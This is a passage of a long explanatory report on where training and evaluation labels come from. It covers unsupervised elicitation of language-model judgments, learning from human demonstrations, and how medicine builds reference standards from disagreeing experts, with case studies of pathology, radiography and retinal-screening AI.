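The reward models themselves differed more clearly. On a standard test, the model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained without any. Its advantage was clearest on two difficult parts of the test, where it scored 66% and most of the other models scored close to chance. A model trained on only 512 human labels did worse than the unsupervised one.

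With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed even thousands of human labels. The stronger model benefited more from human labels in this comparison, although one might have expected them to matter less as models improve. However, these were professional labels, probably much better than the crowdsourced ones. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to do better once models are far better than people at the task.

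### Labels that report facts and labels that state preferences

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which their method, ICM, was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and had a model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun. That poem was always preferred, but the instructions asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

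Nothing in the method could have led the model to the right answer. Labels that favour vivid imagery might be just as consistent as labels that favour the sun, and the score doesn't measure what this particular person likes. But a few labels from that person could reveal the rule.

A man or a woman wrote each blog post before any annotator labeled it, so the annotator can be wrong and a model that ignores the annotator can be right. The labels on these poems record a preference, and without the person who likes the sun, there is no correct answer for the model to find. People can make mistakes even about their own preferences, for instance by overlooking a word in a long poem, but those preferences still determine the correct answer.

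*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the failure. It shows that methods such as ICM succeed when the model's prior expectations approximate the process that produced the data well. Pretraining may provide good expectations about arithmetic, but not about one stranger's private taste. The paper also notes that the search for coherent labels is unsupervised, but the full training pipeline is semi-supervised. Much of the human input is in the pretraining text.

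That text also describes many preferences, so a model doesn't always need new labels to learn one. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a model use ICM to infer how people in 13 countries would answer survey questions. They then gave it the inferred answers as examples and tested it on other questions. It predicted each country's most common answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the real survey. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

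A model can learn how most people in a country answer survey questions from what they and others have written. But the method was unreliable for some countries, including Nigeria. When Mahbub and colleagues added four real Nigerian answers, on questions where the model's inferred answers were least certain, its accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points, to 70%. With four answers to randomly chosen questions, it reached only 42%.

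They attribute the problem to a lack of Nigerian views in the pretraining text. This is plausible, but Britain was also among the three countries with the lowest scores, and British views are common in English writing. The experiment also used only one random seed, so part of the improvement may be luck. Still, the experiment suggests that asking people about preferences the model can't infer is a good use of human labels.

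### When truth is not the most prominent pattern

ICM finds whatever pattern makes the labels fit together best. In the tests so far, that pattern was usually the one the researchers wanted. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the standard datasets make the wanted pattern too easy to find. They tested several methods on harder data. One was a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly labels examples using its earlier answers as a guide. Others were linear probes, which read a judgement from the model's internal activity.

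They first added misleading features. In one test, the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Unusual punctuation or a change of tense had less effect. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but with nearly every method, the model's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

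A model trained without human labels may still repeat human errors from its pretraining data. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods may fail where false human beliefs are consistent and prominent, as widespread misconceptions can be.

The second difficulty was unbalanced data. Canavan and colleagues asked models to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, after training on data in which 99% or all of the sequences were safe. They measured the probability that a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. None of the methods that learned from these unlabelled sequences exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. But some probes worked at least as well when trained only on incorrect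 mathematics solutions as when trained on a balanced set.

The third test mixed mathematics with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. This share would be 50% if the method treated both kinds of claim alike and close to 100% if it worked as intended. None of the methods tested reached 60%.

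Their later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that the substitute for ICM marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. In the poem test, the researchers could see that the method had failed because they knew the intended preference. A confident set of political labels has no comparable sign of failure, so a developer might mistake it for knowledge.

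Combining several methods helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM or any fine-tuned models, and their mix of arithmetic and politics was artificial enough that some methods learned to tell the two subjects apart. Still, their critique shows that good results on balanced sets of factual questions are weak evidence about tasks that people can't check.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that ICM still requires people to supply something like a task description or a constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. They also think people would have to check that the model interprets a constitution as intended. The method gives developers only limited control over the result.

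### From labels to demonstrations

A model trained on demonstrations may learn the writer's habits of reasoning and style along with the answer. True or false labels don't show these habits, so results with labels may underestimate the harm that human demonstrations can do.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former competition mathematicians to write detailed solutions to 50 problems. They fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these solutions, and another copy on solutions to the same problems written by a model already trained to reason. They tested both copies on 256 competition problems.

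| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Human solutions, four successive versions | 3.9% to 5.5% |
| Human solutions edited by a model, better of two versions | 10.0% |
| Reasoning model's correct solutions | 19.3% |
| Reasoning model's incorrect solutions | 21.2% |

Without fine-tuning, the model scored 5.4% with examples of reasoning in its prompt, so it appears to have learned almost nothing useful from the human solutions. A lack of human skill probably doesn't explain this, because the human solutions were correct and training on the reasoning model's wrong solutions worked far better.

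Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions were harder to learn from because the writers' styles varied. People also tend to write up a solution after they have found it, which hides how they got there. The fourth version presented the steps in the order someone might discover them, but that didn't help either. The study used only 50 examples and one main model, so it can't show that human demonstrations of reasoning are generally unsuitable.

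In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) found a way to use expert solutions that otherwise made a model worse. They took 417 competition problems that a smaller Qwen model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Fine-tuning the model on people's solutions to these problems made it worse on new ones. The solutions skipped steps that a human reader could fill in, and the model learned to skip them too.

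Mendes and colleagues addressed this by showing the model each expert solution and having it write out the reasoning in its own way, including the missing steps. But a model that knows the conclusion in advance may force its argument to reach it. They therefore made a second set of predictions with a copy of the model that saw only the key intermediate results, which encouraged it to jump between them. Training moved the student model towards the predictions made with the full solution and away from those made with the intermediate results alone. After training, the student was more likely to solve new problems at least once in 128 attempts, with gains of up to 31%.

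Rewriting might also help with demonstrations from people less skilled than the model, since it would remove their habits of presentation. But Mendes and colleagues used expert solutions. The tendency to force an argument towards a known result would be more dangerous if that result were wrong, because the model could turn a weak demonstrator's brief mistake into a long, persuasive defence of it.

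## How medicine makes a reference standard from experts who disagree

For many medical conditions, researchers have no verified answers to compare human labels with. No single error-free test exists for heart failure, most psychiatric disorders or, in living patients, Alzheimer's disease. To measure how well a blood test or an AI model detects such a condition, researchers therefore ask doctors which patients have it. They use the doctors' answer as the reference standard and count any departure from it as an error.

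Doctors often disagree, so medical researchers have developed several ways to turn conflicting opinions into one answer. AI developers use the same methods to label medical data. How well these methods work depends on whether the experts' errors are independent or systematic, as with a vote among a model's demonstrators.

### How often pathologists disagree

Doctors usually treat a pathologist's reading of a breast biopsy as the truth, both in choosing treatment and in research. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) tested how consistent these readings are. The study sampled 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, deliberately including many from the difficult middle categories. Each of 115 practising pathologists from eight US states read 60 of the biopsies, with one slide per biopsy.

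A panel of three internationally recognized breast pathologists made the reference diagnoses. They read all 240 cases independently, then held four full-day meetings to resolve their disagreements. The table shows the share of the 115 pathologists' readings that matched the panel's diagnosis. Atypia means abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is an early form of breast cancer confined to the milk ducts.

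| Panel's diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall agreement was 75.3%. It was lowest in the middle of the scale because breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and the categories impose boundaries on it. If a pathologist reads a woman's atypia as DCIS, she may have surgery or radiation she doesn't need. Elmore and colleagues estimate that between 64,000 and 160,000 American women receive a diagnosis of atypia each year.

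Before their meetings, the panel members also disagreed with one another on 60 of the 240 cases. Their first readings matched the panel's final verdicts 90% of the time overall and 80% for atypia. These rates are higher than the other pathologists', but the comparison is unfair because the panel members had helped to reach those verdicts.

Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. In 17 of the cases that had divided the panel, its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Replacing the panel's diagnosis with the participants' in those cases changed the results little.

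The pathologists had some idea of when they were likely to differ from the panel. They matched it in 79% of the readings they were confident about and 60% of the others.

### Votes, arbiters and discussions

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is a majority vote. Three readers judge each case separately, and any answer that at least two of them give becomes the reference. A vote works well against careless mistakes, but a reader who noticed something the other two overlooked can be outvoted. Unless the researchers keep the count, the reference also doesn't show whether all three readers agreed.

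Another method sends disputed cases to a senior arbiter. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a survey of diabetic eye disease in northern Egypt, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph. If they disagreed, one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience decided, so the reference for a disputed photograph is one person's opinion. This method uses little of the consultants' time, but they never see a photograph that all three graders misread in the same way.

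Readers can also discuss a case until they agree. Unlike a vote, discussion lets one reader point out evidence that the others missed. But readers may give way to a colleague because the colleague is senior, persistent or talks more, and a meeting of several specialists is hard to arrange.

The Delphi method is meant to let experts exchange reasons without being influenced by each other's status. In its original form, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator sends back a summary of everyone's answers and comments, and the experts answer again, often over several rounds. Many medical panels use a modified version in which the experts first answer alone and then meet, as Elmore's panel did. Meeting in person makes it easier to argue about details, but it brings back the influence of status.

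The facilitator of a Delphi panel also has influence, because the choice of questions can create or conceal disagreement. *Delphi*, a paper on the method's use in transplant medicine, describes a panel that had to label 37 biopsies as showing or not showing a certain kind of damage to small blood vessels. Some members couldn't decide, so the facilitator set that round aside and ran another with "equivocal" as a third option. If the facilitator had kept the two options, the panel might have produced a complete set of labels in which some were little more than guesses.

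Experts sometimes use Delphi rounds to decide what the reference standard should be. In *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms*, a panel agreed on which classification of this eye disease to use and on combining photographs with cross-sectional scans, but not on the minimum age for screening. A panel that chooses a standard is partly setting a rule, so its members can't be wrong in quite the same way as a radiologist who misses a fracture.

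More recently, researchers have moved adjudication online. Each reader opens a disputed image at a convenient time, sees the others' labels and comments, and gives a new label. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 photographs, one panel in person and four with an online tool. The online panels' final grades agreed with the in-person panel's, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. This version of kappa penalizes small differences in severity only lightly, so some grades may have differed by one step. The two online panels that worked through a list of specific features reached agreement in fewer rounds than the two that graded severity alone.

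An online tool can hide the readers' names, which removes the effect of seniority. Some pressure to conform remains, because a reader can still see that the other two disagree.

### Two panels reading the same X-rays

If a method of settling disagreements works well, two panels that use it separately should reach similar answers. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues tested this in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), using 1,100 chest X-rays from India. For each X-ray, they formed two panels of three radiologists, one panel from each of two separate groups. The radiologists first read the X-ray alone, then discussed disagreements within their panel in up to two rounds of anonymous online comments. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

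The table shows the agreement between individual readers and then between the two panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Under the any-reader rule, a finding counts as present if any of the three readers reports it.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any-reader rule | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
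| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Air around the lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Majority voting improved on single readers for every finding, but the best method depended on why the readers disagreed. Readers tended to miss subtle fractures but accept them once someone pointed them out. A majority vote discards a fracture that only one reader saw, while discussion and the any-reader rule keep it. For fluid in the lungs, readers saw the same faint markings but disagreed about whether they were severe enough to count, so discussing the threshold helped.

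Discussion can therefore let the one reader who is right persuade the other two, which voting can't do. The result resembles the skill selection that Abreu and colleagues described, but it depends on the readers recognizing a good argument.

Most disagreements within a panel ended within two rounds, but the panels didn't always settle on the same answer. On one X-ray, readers disagreed about whether there was air around the lung. One panel eventually decided there was, and the other decided there wasn't. After discussion, one panel also reported between 25 and 66 more positive cases than the other for each finding except fractures.

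Duggan and colleagues measured whether the answers were reproducible, but they had no CT scans to show which panel was right. They suggest choosing the method to fit the finding, and add that for some findings, such as nodules, researchers may need another kind of scan.

### What published panels do

Medical papers often say only that a panel of experts reached a consensus. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how panels reached their diagnoses in 81 studies published up to May 2012. In each study, at least two experts had made the final diagnosis from several test results. Thirty of the studies were about psychiatric disorders, including dementia, and 27 about heart or lung disease.

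Panels were usually small. Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used two members and 18 used three, and the largest panel had nine. A two-member panel can't settle a disagreement by voting. Bertens and colleagues also consider three or fewer members a low number, because researchers use panels precisely because the diagnosis is difficult. About three-fifths of the panels whose membership the studies described included more than one kind of specialist.

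Nearly all the panels worked from written summaries. Only nine studies also gave the experts original material such as X-ray images, so most panels had no way to notice a mistake in the summary. Four-fifths of the panels knew the patient's medical history or the results of a physical examination, and about half had imaging results. Only about a quarter knew what had happened to the patient afterwards.

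In 51 studies the panel decided as a group, and in 17 the researchers combined the members' separate opinions. Some panels discussed every patient and others only the difficult ones. Bertens and colleagues counted 17 combinations of how members first assessed the cases, how they decided and how they dealt with disagreements.

They also found that 83% of the studies left out information another team would need to repeat the procedure. Only 29 of the 81 explained how the panel handled disagreements. A reader of the other 52 can't tell whether a "consensus diagnosis" came from an open discussion, a vote or the opinion of the most senior person. Only 17 studies gave any figure for how well the experts agreed. Reporting had not improved over the years, even though guidelines for diagnostic research had been published. The review is old, and practice may have changed.

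Bertens and colleagues recommend recording how certain the panel was about each diagnosis, so that researchers can give doubtful cases less weight. Most studies that described their categories recorded only whether the disease was present or absent. *Dementia ascertainment in India and development of nation‐specific cutoffs* recorded some of the uncertainty. Three clinicians rated each person's dementia from standardized records, and a panel reviewed any disagreements online. If the panel couldn't agree, the researchers recorded the majority's rating and flagged it.

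### When agreement rises and confidence does not

Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, measured how discussion changes experts' judgments. They tried out a panel procedure on 11 patients from a Dutch memory clinic with suspected Alzheimer's or a similar disease. Three experts read a written summary of each case and answered three questions: how impaired the patient was, what the most likely cause was, and whether the patient had declined over two years. The experts then met to discuss the cases they disagreed on, with a facilitator to make sure everyone spoke.

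Before the meeting, all three experts gave the same answer to an average of 52% of the questions. Afterwards they agreed on 94%. Their average confidence was 85% both times.

The experts were probably too confident before the meeting. When three experts don't all agree, at most two of them can be right. Even if every unanimous answer and every majority answer was correct, only 52% + (2/3 × 48%), or 84%, of their initial individual answers could have been right. An average confidence of 85% would have been justified only if the majority was never wrong.

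More information didn't increase the experts' agreement either. They had first answered the questions using only the results of each patient's first visit, with a prediction in place of the question about decline. At that stage they agreed on 70% of the answers and were 76% confident. Learning what happened over the next two years raised their confidence but lowered their agreement to 52%. Agreement fell most on the question of decline, apparently because the experts hadn't settled how much worse a patient had to become to count as having declined.

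Agreement could have risen without any gain in accuracy. One expert thought the members did not contribute equally to the discussion, and the researchers suspect that the least experienced member may have deferred to the others. The researchers also counted a mixed diagnosis of Alzheimer's and vascular disease as agreeing with a diagnosis of either disease alone. With only 11 patients, a single case changes the figure for any question by nine percentage points.

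To find out whether a panel's agreement makes it more accurate, researchers need to know the right answers. Gabel, Foster and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of consensus panel diagnosis in dementia*, used the records of 45 patients in whom pathologists had confirmed Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. One panel had six trainees and another had six experienced physicians. The members diagnosed each case alone, then discussed it until they agreed.

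According to Alzforum's *Dementia Diagnosis*, a news report on the study, a panel of trainees and a panel of experts were each right about 84% of the time when they had only written clinical information. Working alone, trainees were right about 70% of the time and experts nearly 80%. Discussion was 3.5 times as likely to improve a member's diagnosis as to make it worse. The trainee panel therefore did better than a typical expert working alone, which is a human counterpart to a model that outperforms all its demonstrators. But the panels also agreed on the wrong diagnosis in about one in six cases.

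When the panels could see brain scans, discussion no longer improved accuracy. Individuals and panels were both about 90% accurate. None of the members was a radiologist, and all had the same short training in reading the scans. Gabel attributes the lost benefit to members reasoning in similar ways and so making the same mistakes. With the written records, they had relied on different medical backgrounds. This explanation fits the theory of voting well, but accuracy with the scans was already high, which left less room for improvement.

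Agreement among experts is better evidence of accuracy when they reach it separately and for different reasons. A panel that agrees after discussion may be right, but the third member may have given in only because the other two kept arguing.

### Estimating each rater's errors

All the procedures so far, apart from sending cases to a senior arbiter, treat the experts as equals, at least formally. Dawid and Skene's method of 1979, which shares its basic idea with the relabelling method that Anthropic's agents found, instead weights each rater's answers by an estimate of that rater's reliability. It works in four steps:

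1. Make a first guess at each case's diagnosis, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity and how common the disease is.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each case has the disease, given how the raters voted.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

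Suppose raters A, B and C all examine the same 1,000 patients, half of whom have a disease. A is right 95% of the time, B and C are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The algorithm receives only their votes.

Majority voting gives the first set of guesses. By that standard, A appears to be right 89% of the time and B and C 79% each. Now consider the patients for whom A alone reported the disease. Their probability of having it is

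$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.89 \times 0.21 \times 0.21}{0.5 \times 0.89 \times 0.21 \times 0.21 + 0.5 \times 0.11 \times 0.79 \times 0.79} \approx 0.36$$

The majority vote classified these patients as healthy, but the algorithm now counts each as 36% diseased. This raises its estimate of A's reliability relative to the others', which raises the patients' probability of disease. That probability passes 50% by the third round. The table gives the results for every pattern of votes.

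| Who reported the disease | Patients | Probability after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 235 | 99% | 99% |
| A and one other | 210 | 89% | 95% |
| A alone | 55 | 36% | 78% |
| B and C, but not A | 55 | 64% | 22% |
| B alone or C alone | 210 | 11% | 5% |
| Nobody | 235 | 1% | 1% |

The algorithm correctly estimates accuracy at 95% for A and 70% for each of the other two. If each patient then receives the more probable diagnosis, 950 of the 1,000 diagnoses are right, compared with 889 under a majority vote.

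Agreement between raters indicates how reliable each one is. Rater A agrees with B on 680 patients and with C on 680, but B and C agree on only 580. If the raters' errors are independent, they agree beyond chance only because they are all responding to the truth, so the one who agrees most with the others must be the most reliable.

This reasoning fails when raters share errors. Suppose B and C trained under the same teacher and always give the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. Their answer now always wins the majority vote, so in step 2 they appear to be perfect, and A appears to be right only 68% of the time. Further rounds change nothing, so the final diagnoses are 70% accurate, although A alone would have been right 95% of the time.

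The ratings alone may not reveal that this has happened. With three raters and a yes/no question, the model has seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the frequency of the disease. The votes also provide seven independent numbers, so the model can usually fit them perfectly whether or not its assumption is true. Adding raters makes some checks possible, and a few cases with known answers would help more.

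Medical researchers apply the same idea to tests and call it latent class analysis. They treat the true diagnosis as an unobserved category and use the test results to help estimate it. Smith, Takwoingi and colleagues (2018), in *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, compared this method with an expert panel. The Eustachian tube connects the middle ear to the back of the nose, and doctors have no agreed way to tell when it isn't opening properly. The team gave 116 patients many different tests. Six specialists, in two panels of three, diagnosed the same patients from their histories and routine examinations.

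Both panels diagnosed the same 20 patients and agreed on 15 of them, with a kappa of 0.55. To settle disagreements, the researchers had decided in advance to prefer a diagnosis that all three members of a panel had reached independently, then one reached through discussion, and finally one reached by a two-to-one vote. These rules left two patients without a diagnosis, and the researchers excluded them from further analysis.

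Overall, the panels diagnosed a blocked or poorly opening tube in 49% of the patients. A latent class analysis that excluded the panels' diagnoses estimated the figure at about 32%. These diagnoses correlated with patients' answers to symptom questionnaires, but not with most measurements of whether the tube opened.

The experts may have been wrong about many patients, but the statistical result isn't clearly correct either. Most of the tests in the model measured how the tube opens, so the category it found was bound to reflect that. Smith and colleagues tried to satisfy the independence assumption by choosing tests that worked in different ways, which required their own judgement. Like the methods that train a model on its own most coherent labels, latent class analysis finds the pattern that best connects the data, but someone still has to decide whether that pattern is the disease.

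### Tests that influence their own reference standard

If experts see the result of the test being evaluated, such as a new blood test, while they are deciding who has the disease, their diagnoses will tend to agree with it, and the test will look more accurate than it is. This is called incorporation bias. Of the 53 studies in Bertens's review that addressed this problem, 23 withheld the test result from the panel, while 21 gave the panel all the information, including the result.

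Withholding a result may lead the experts to make more mistakes. Two of the studies dealt with this by having the panel diagnose each patient twice, first without the new test and then with it. The difference shows how much the result influenced the panel, but not which diagnosis was right.

A related problem is that knowing an earlier diagnosis can influence an expert's later one. The three experts in the Dutch pilot rated the influence of their first diagnosis on their final one at 5.7 out of 10 on average.

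In studies of AI, the reference standard can include the model's own output. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* evaluated a model in a nationwide eye-screening programme, using reference grades from retina specialists. But if the specialists hadn't adjudicated an image, and the model and the programme's human grader agreed on the severity of the disease, the researchers took that grade as correct. If both gave the same wrong grade to 30 of these images, all 30 grades would count as correct for both.

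This shortcut saves specialists a lot of time, but how much harm it does depends on how often the model and a person make the same mistake. A model trained on human grades may well have learned to repeat human mistakes.

*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* took more precautions. The system judged from eye scans whether a patient's macular degeneration was active. Three senior specialists re-examined every case where the system and the treating clinician had disagreed, without seeing either conclusion. They judged each case first from the current scan, then after adding earlier scans, and finally with the full clinical record.

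Re-examining only the disagreements can still favour the AI system, because the specialists may decide that some of its apparent errors were correct but never check its apparent successes for mistakes. As a partial check, the researchers also had the specialists re-examine 25 cases in which the system and the clinician had agreed.

### Biopsies, follow-up and regulators

Evidence from outside the panel is the best protection against errors that all its members share, but it is rare in published studies. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 studies, and only ten compared the panel's diagnoses with those from another method. Four of those ten used the later course of the patients' illness for the comparison.

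A biopsy provides new information about a suspicious scan, but a pathologist still has to interpret it, and Elmore's results show how uncertain that interpretation can be. Doctors also rarely biopsy patients whose scans look normal, so cases that everyone missed tend to go undetected. Even an autopsy is imperfect. Handels and colleagues note that pathologists don't always agree about the brain tissue of people with dementia, and that the damage they find doesn't exactly match the symptoms the person had.

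Follow-up can reveal a disease that was too slight to see at first, but it takes time, and some patients drop out. Those who stay may receive different tests and treatments, often because of what their doctors already suspect. In the Dutch pilot, the experts thought two years was sometimes too short, and the researchers suggested three to five. The longer the follow-up, the harder it is to tell whether a disease was present at the start or developed later.

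Handels and colleagues consider a randomized trial the best way to evaluate a diagnostic test. Some patients receive the test and others don't, and the researchers compare what happens to the two groups. A trial can show that a test helps patients even if nobody can establish which diagnoses were correct. But it is slow and expensive, and it shows little about a test for a disease that doctors can't yet treat.

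Regulators often have to judge AI devices before such evidence exists. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell a device that uses AI, including information on how they manage data and validate performance. The recommendations are not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

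The agency intends to decide what testing a device needs according to its risk. It also encourages manufacturers who use new validation methods to discuss their plans early. A company whose reference standard depends on a divided panel or a statistical model would have good reason to do so.

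## Whether better labels made better medical models

Panels and adjudication usually produce better labels than one doctor's opinion, but they take a lot of specialists' time. Developers have to decide whether to use that time on labels for training a model, choosing between versions of it, or testing the finished product. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used image classifiers. Little can be learned from those classifiers about what AI can do now, but the effect of label errors on them is still informative.

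### Where retinal graders go wrong

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and graders look for this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, then settle their disagreements. The specialists' consensus was that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease.

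Working alone, the specialists had detected 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of these cases. Their majority vote detected 88.1%, missing 25 cases, and in 22 of those the majority had seen no disease. False alarms were rare. Discussion raised the majority's grade for 97 photographs and lowered it for 16. These figures may overstate the specialists' accuracy, because they were measured against the specialists' own consensus.

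Three ophthalmologists who were not retina specialists graded the same photographs. Each detected about 75% of the cases, and their majority vote detected 83.8%. That vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 grades. A specialist recorded the likely cause of each difference, and many involved microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are often the first sign of the disease.

| Cause of the difference | Photographs | Ophthalmologists' grade too low | Too high |
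|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Image artifact or real lesion | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the damage | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The two most common causes of error each pushed grades mostly in one direction. Graders who missed microaneurysms nearly always graded too low, and those who disagreed with the specialists about artifacts, such as dust on the lens, usually graded too high. Dust can also leave the same spot on many photographs. Because these errors are at least partly systematic, adding more ophthalmologists to the vote would probably not have removed them.

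### Why the retinal model improved

Krause and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, trained a model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades from screening centres, ophthalmologists and trainees. They used another 3,737 photographs, which specialists had adjudicated, only to choose settings such as image resolution and network design.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random one without the disease. The table shows the results for moderate or worse disease, scored against two answer keys.

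| Answer key | Earlier model | Earlier model with higher resolution | Full new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The journal abstract, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), gives the starting figure against the consensus as 0.934.

Better labels do not explain the whole rise from 0.942 to 0.986. The new model received images 779 pixels wide instead of 299, so a microaneurysm that had filled one pixel or less now covered about seven. The higher resolution alone produced 0.018 of the 0.044 gain. The new model also had a newer network design and many more training images. The team did not report results for the same model tuned without adjudicated grades, so the contribution of those grades is unknown. Krause and colleagues did not adjudicate the training labels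 and left that experiment to future work.

Their results do support the narrower claim that a small set of careful labels can steer choices about a model trained on a large, noisy set. The adjudicated photographs made up only 0.22% of the development data. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but only slightly when measured against the majority vote. A team with only majority votes might have decided that higher resolution wasn't worthwhile. For moderate or worse disease, however, the benefit of resolution was at least as clear when measured against the majority vote.

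The final model missed 6 of the 210 cases and raised 123 false alarms, while the ophthalmologists' majority decision missed 34 and raised 31. The team had set the model to favour sensitivity, and judged it about as good as individual ophthalmologists and retina specialists. A model trained mostly on ordinary grades had therefore matched specialists but not clearly surpassed them.

### Modelling each doctor separately

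Developers can also improve a model by making better use of the labels they already have. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used 126,522 retinal photographs that 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded. Two doctors grading the same photograph agreed only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor grading a photograph again gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time.

The usual approach trains a model to predict the doctors' average opinion. Guan and colleagues instead trained a network with a separate output to predict the grades of each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs, plus one output for all the rest. In a second stage, the network learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor. For each photograph, it combined the predictions for doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights to better match the grades from doctors who had.

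They tested the methods on 3,547 photographs with grades adjudicated by retina specialists.

| Method | Wrong grades |
|---|---|
| Predict the average opinion | 23.83% |
| Predict the average opinion, after estimating each doctor's reliability | 23.74% |
| Predict each doctor, then average | 21.86% |
| Predict each doctor, then take a weighted average | 20.58% |

The best method made about 14% fewer errors than the method in the first row. The method in the second row, which is descended from Dawid and Skene's, barely helped. Letting the weights vary from image to image brought no further improvement.

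This is good evidence that combining several opinions into one label discards useful information. But the weighting favors doctors whose grades predict their colleagues' grades, so it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the doctors shared. The study also doesn't show whether the model was more accurate than the doctors it learned from, because it reports how often the doctors agreed with one another, not how often they were right.

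### The retinal model in Thailand's screening programme

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* later compared Krause's model with 13 professional graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Some graders were ophthalmologists and others were nurses or technicians, and each read the photographs from their own region.

The model detected 97% of moderate or worse disease, while the graders together detected about 74%. The model's specificity was slightly lower, at 96% compared with the graders' 98%. The graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% in one region to 91% in another. Of 602 photographs showing severe or worse disease, the graders failed to refer 73 and the model failed to refer 20.

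These figures are too high for both the model and the graders, because most grades on which the two agreed were accepted as correct. The specialists did check a 5% sample of the agreements, and the researchers used it to estimate the errors that both had made. After this correction, the model's estimated sensitivity was still higher, at 86% compared with 61% for the graders. The study excluded any photograph that either the model or the grader classed as too poor to grade, which may have favoured the model.

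The model was trained on ordinary grades and was more sensitive than ordinary graders in another country. However, those graders hadn't labeled its training data, and the team had chosen its threshold to catch as much disease as possible. The comparison is better evidence that the model was useful for screening than that it had overcome the errors in its training labels.

### The same skin lesions with two sets of labels

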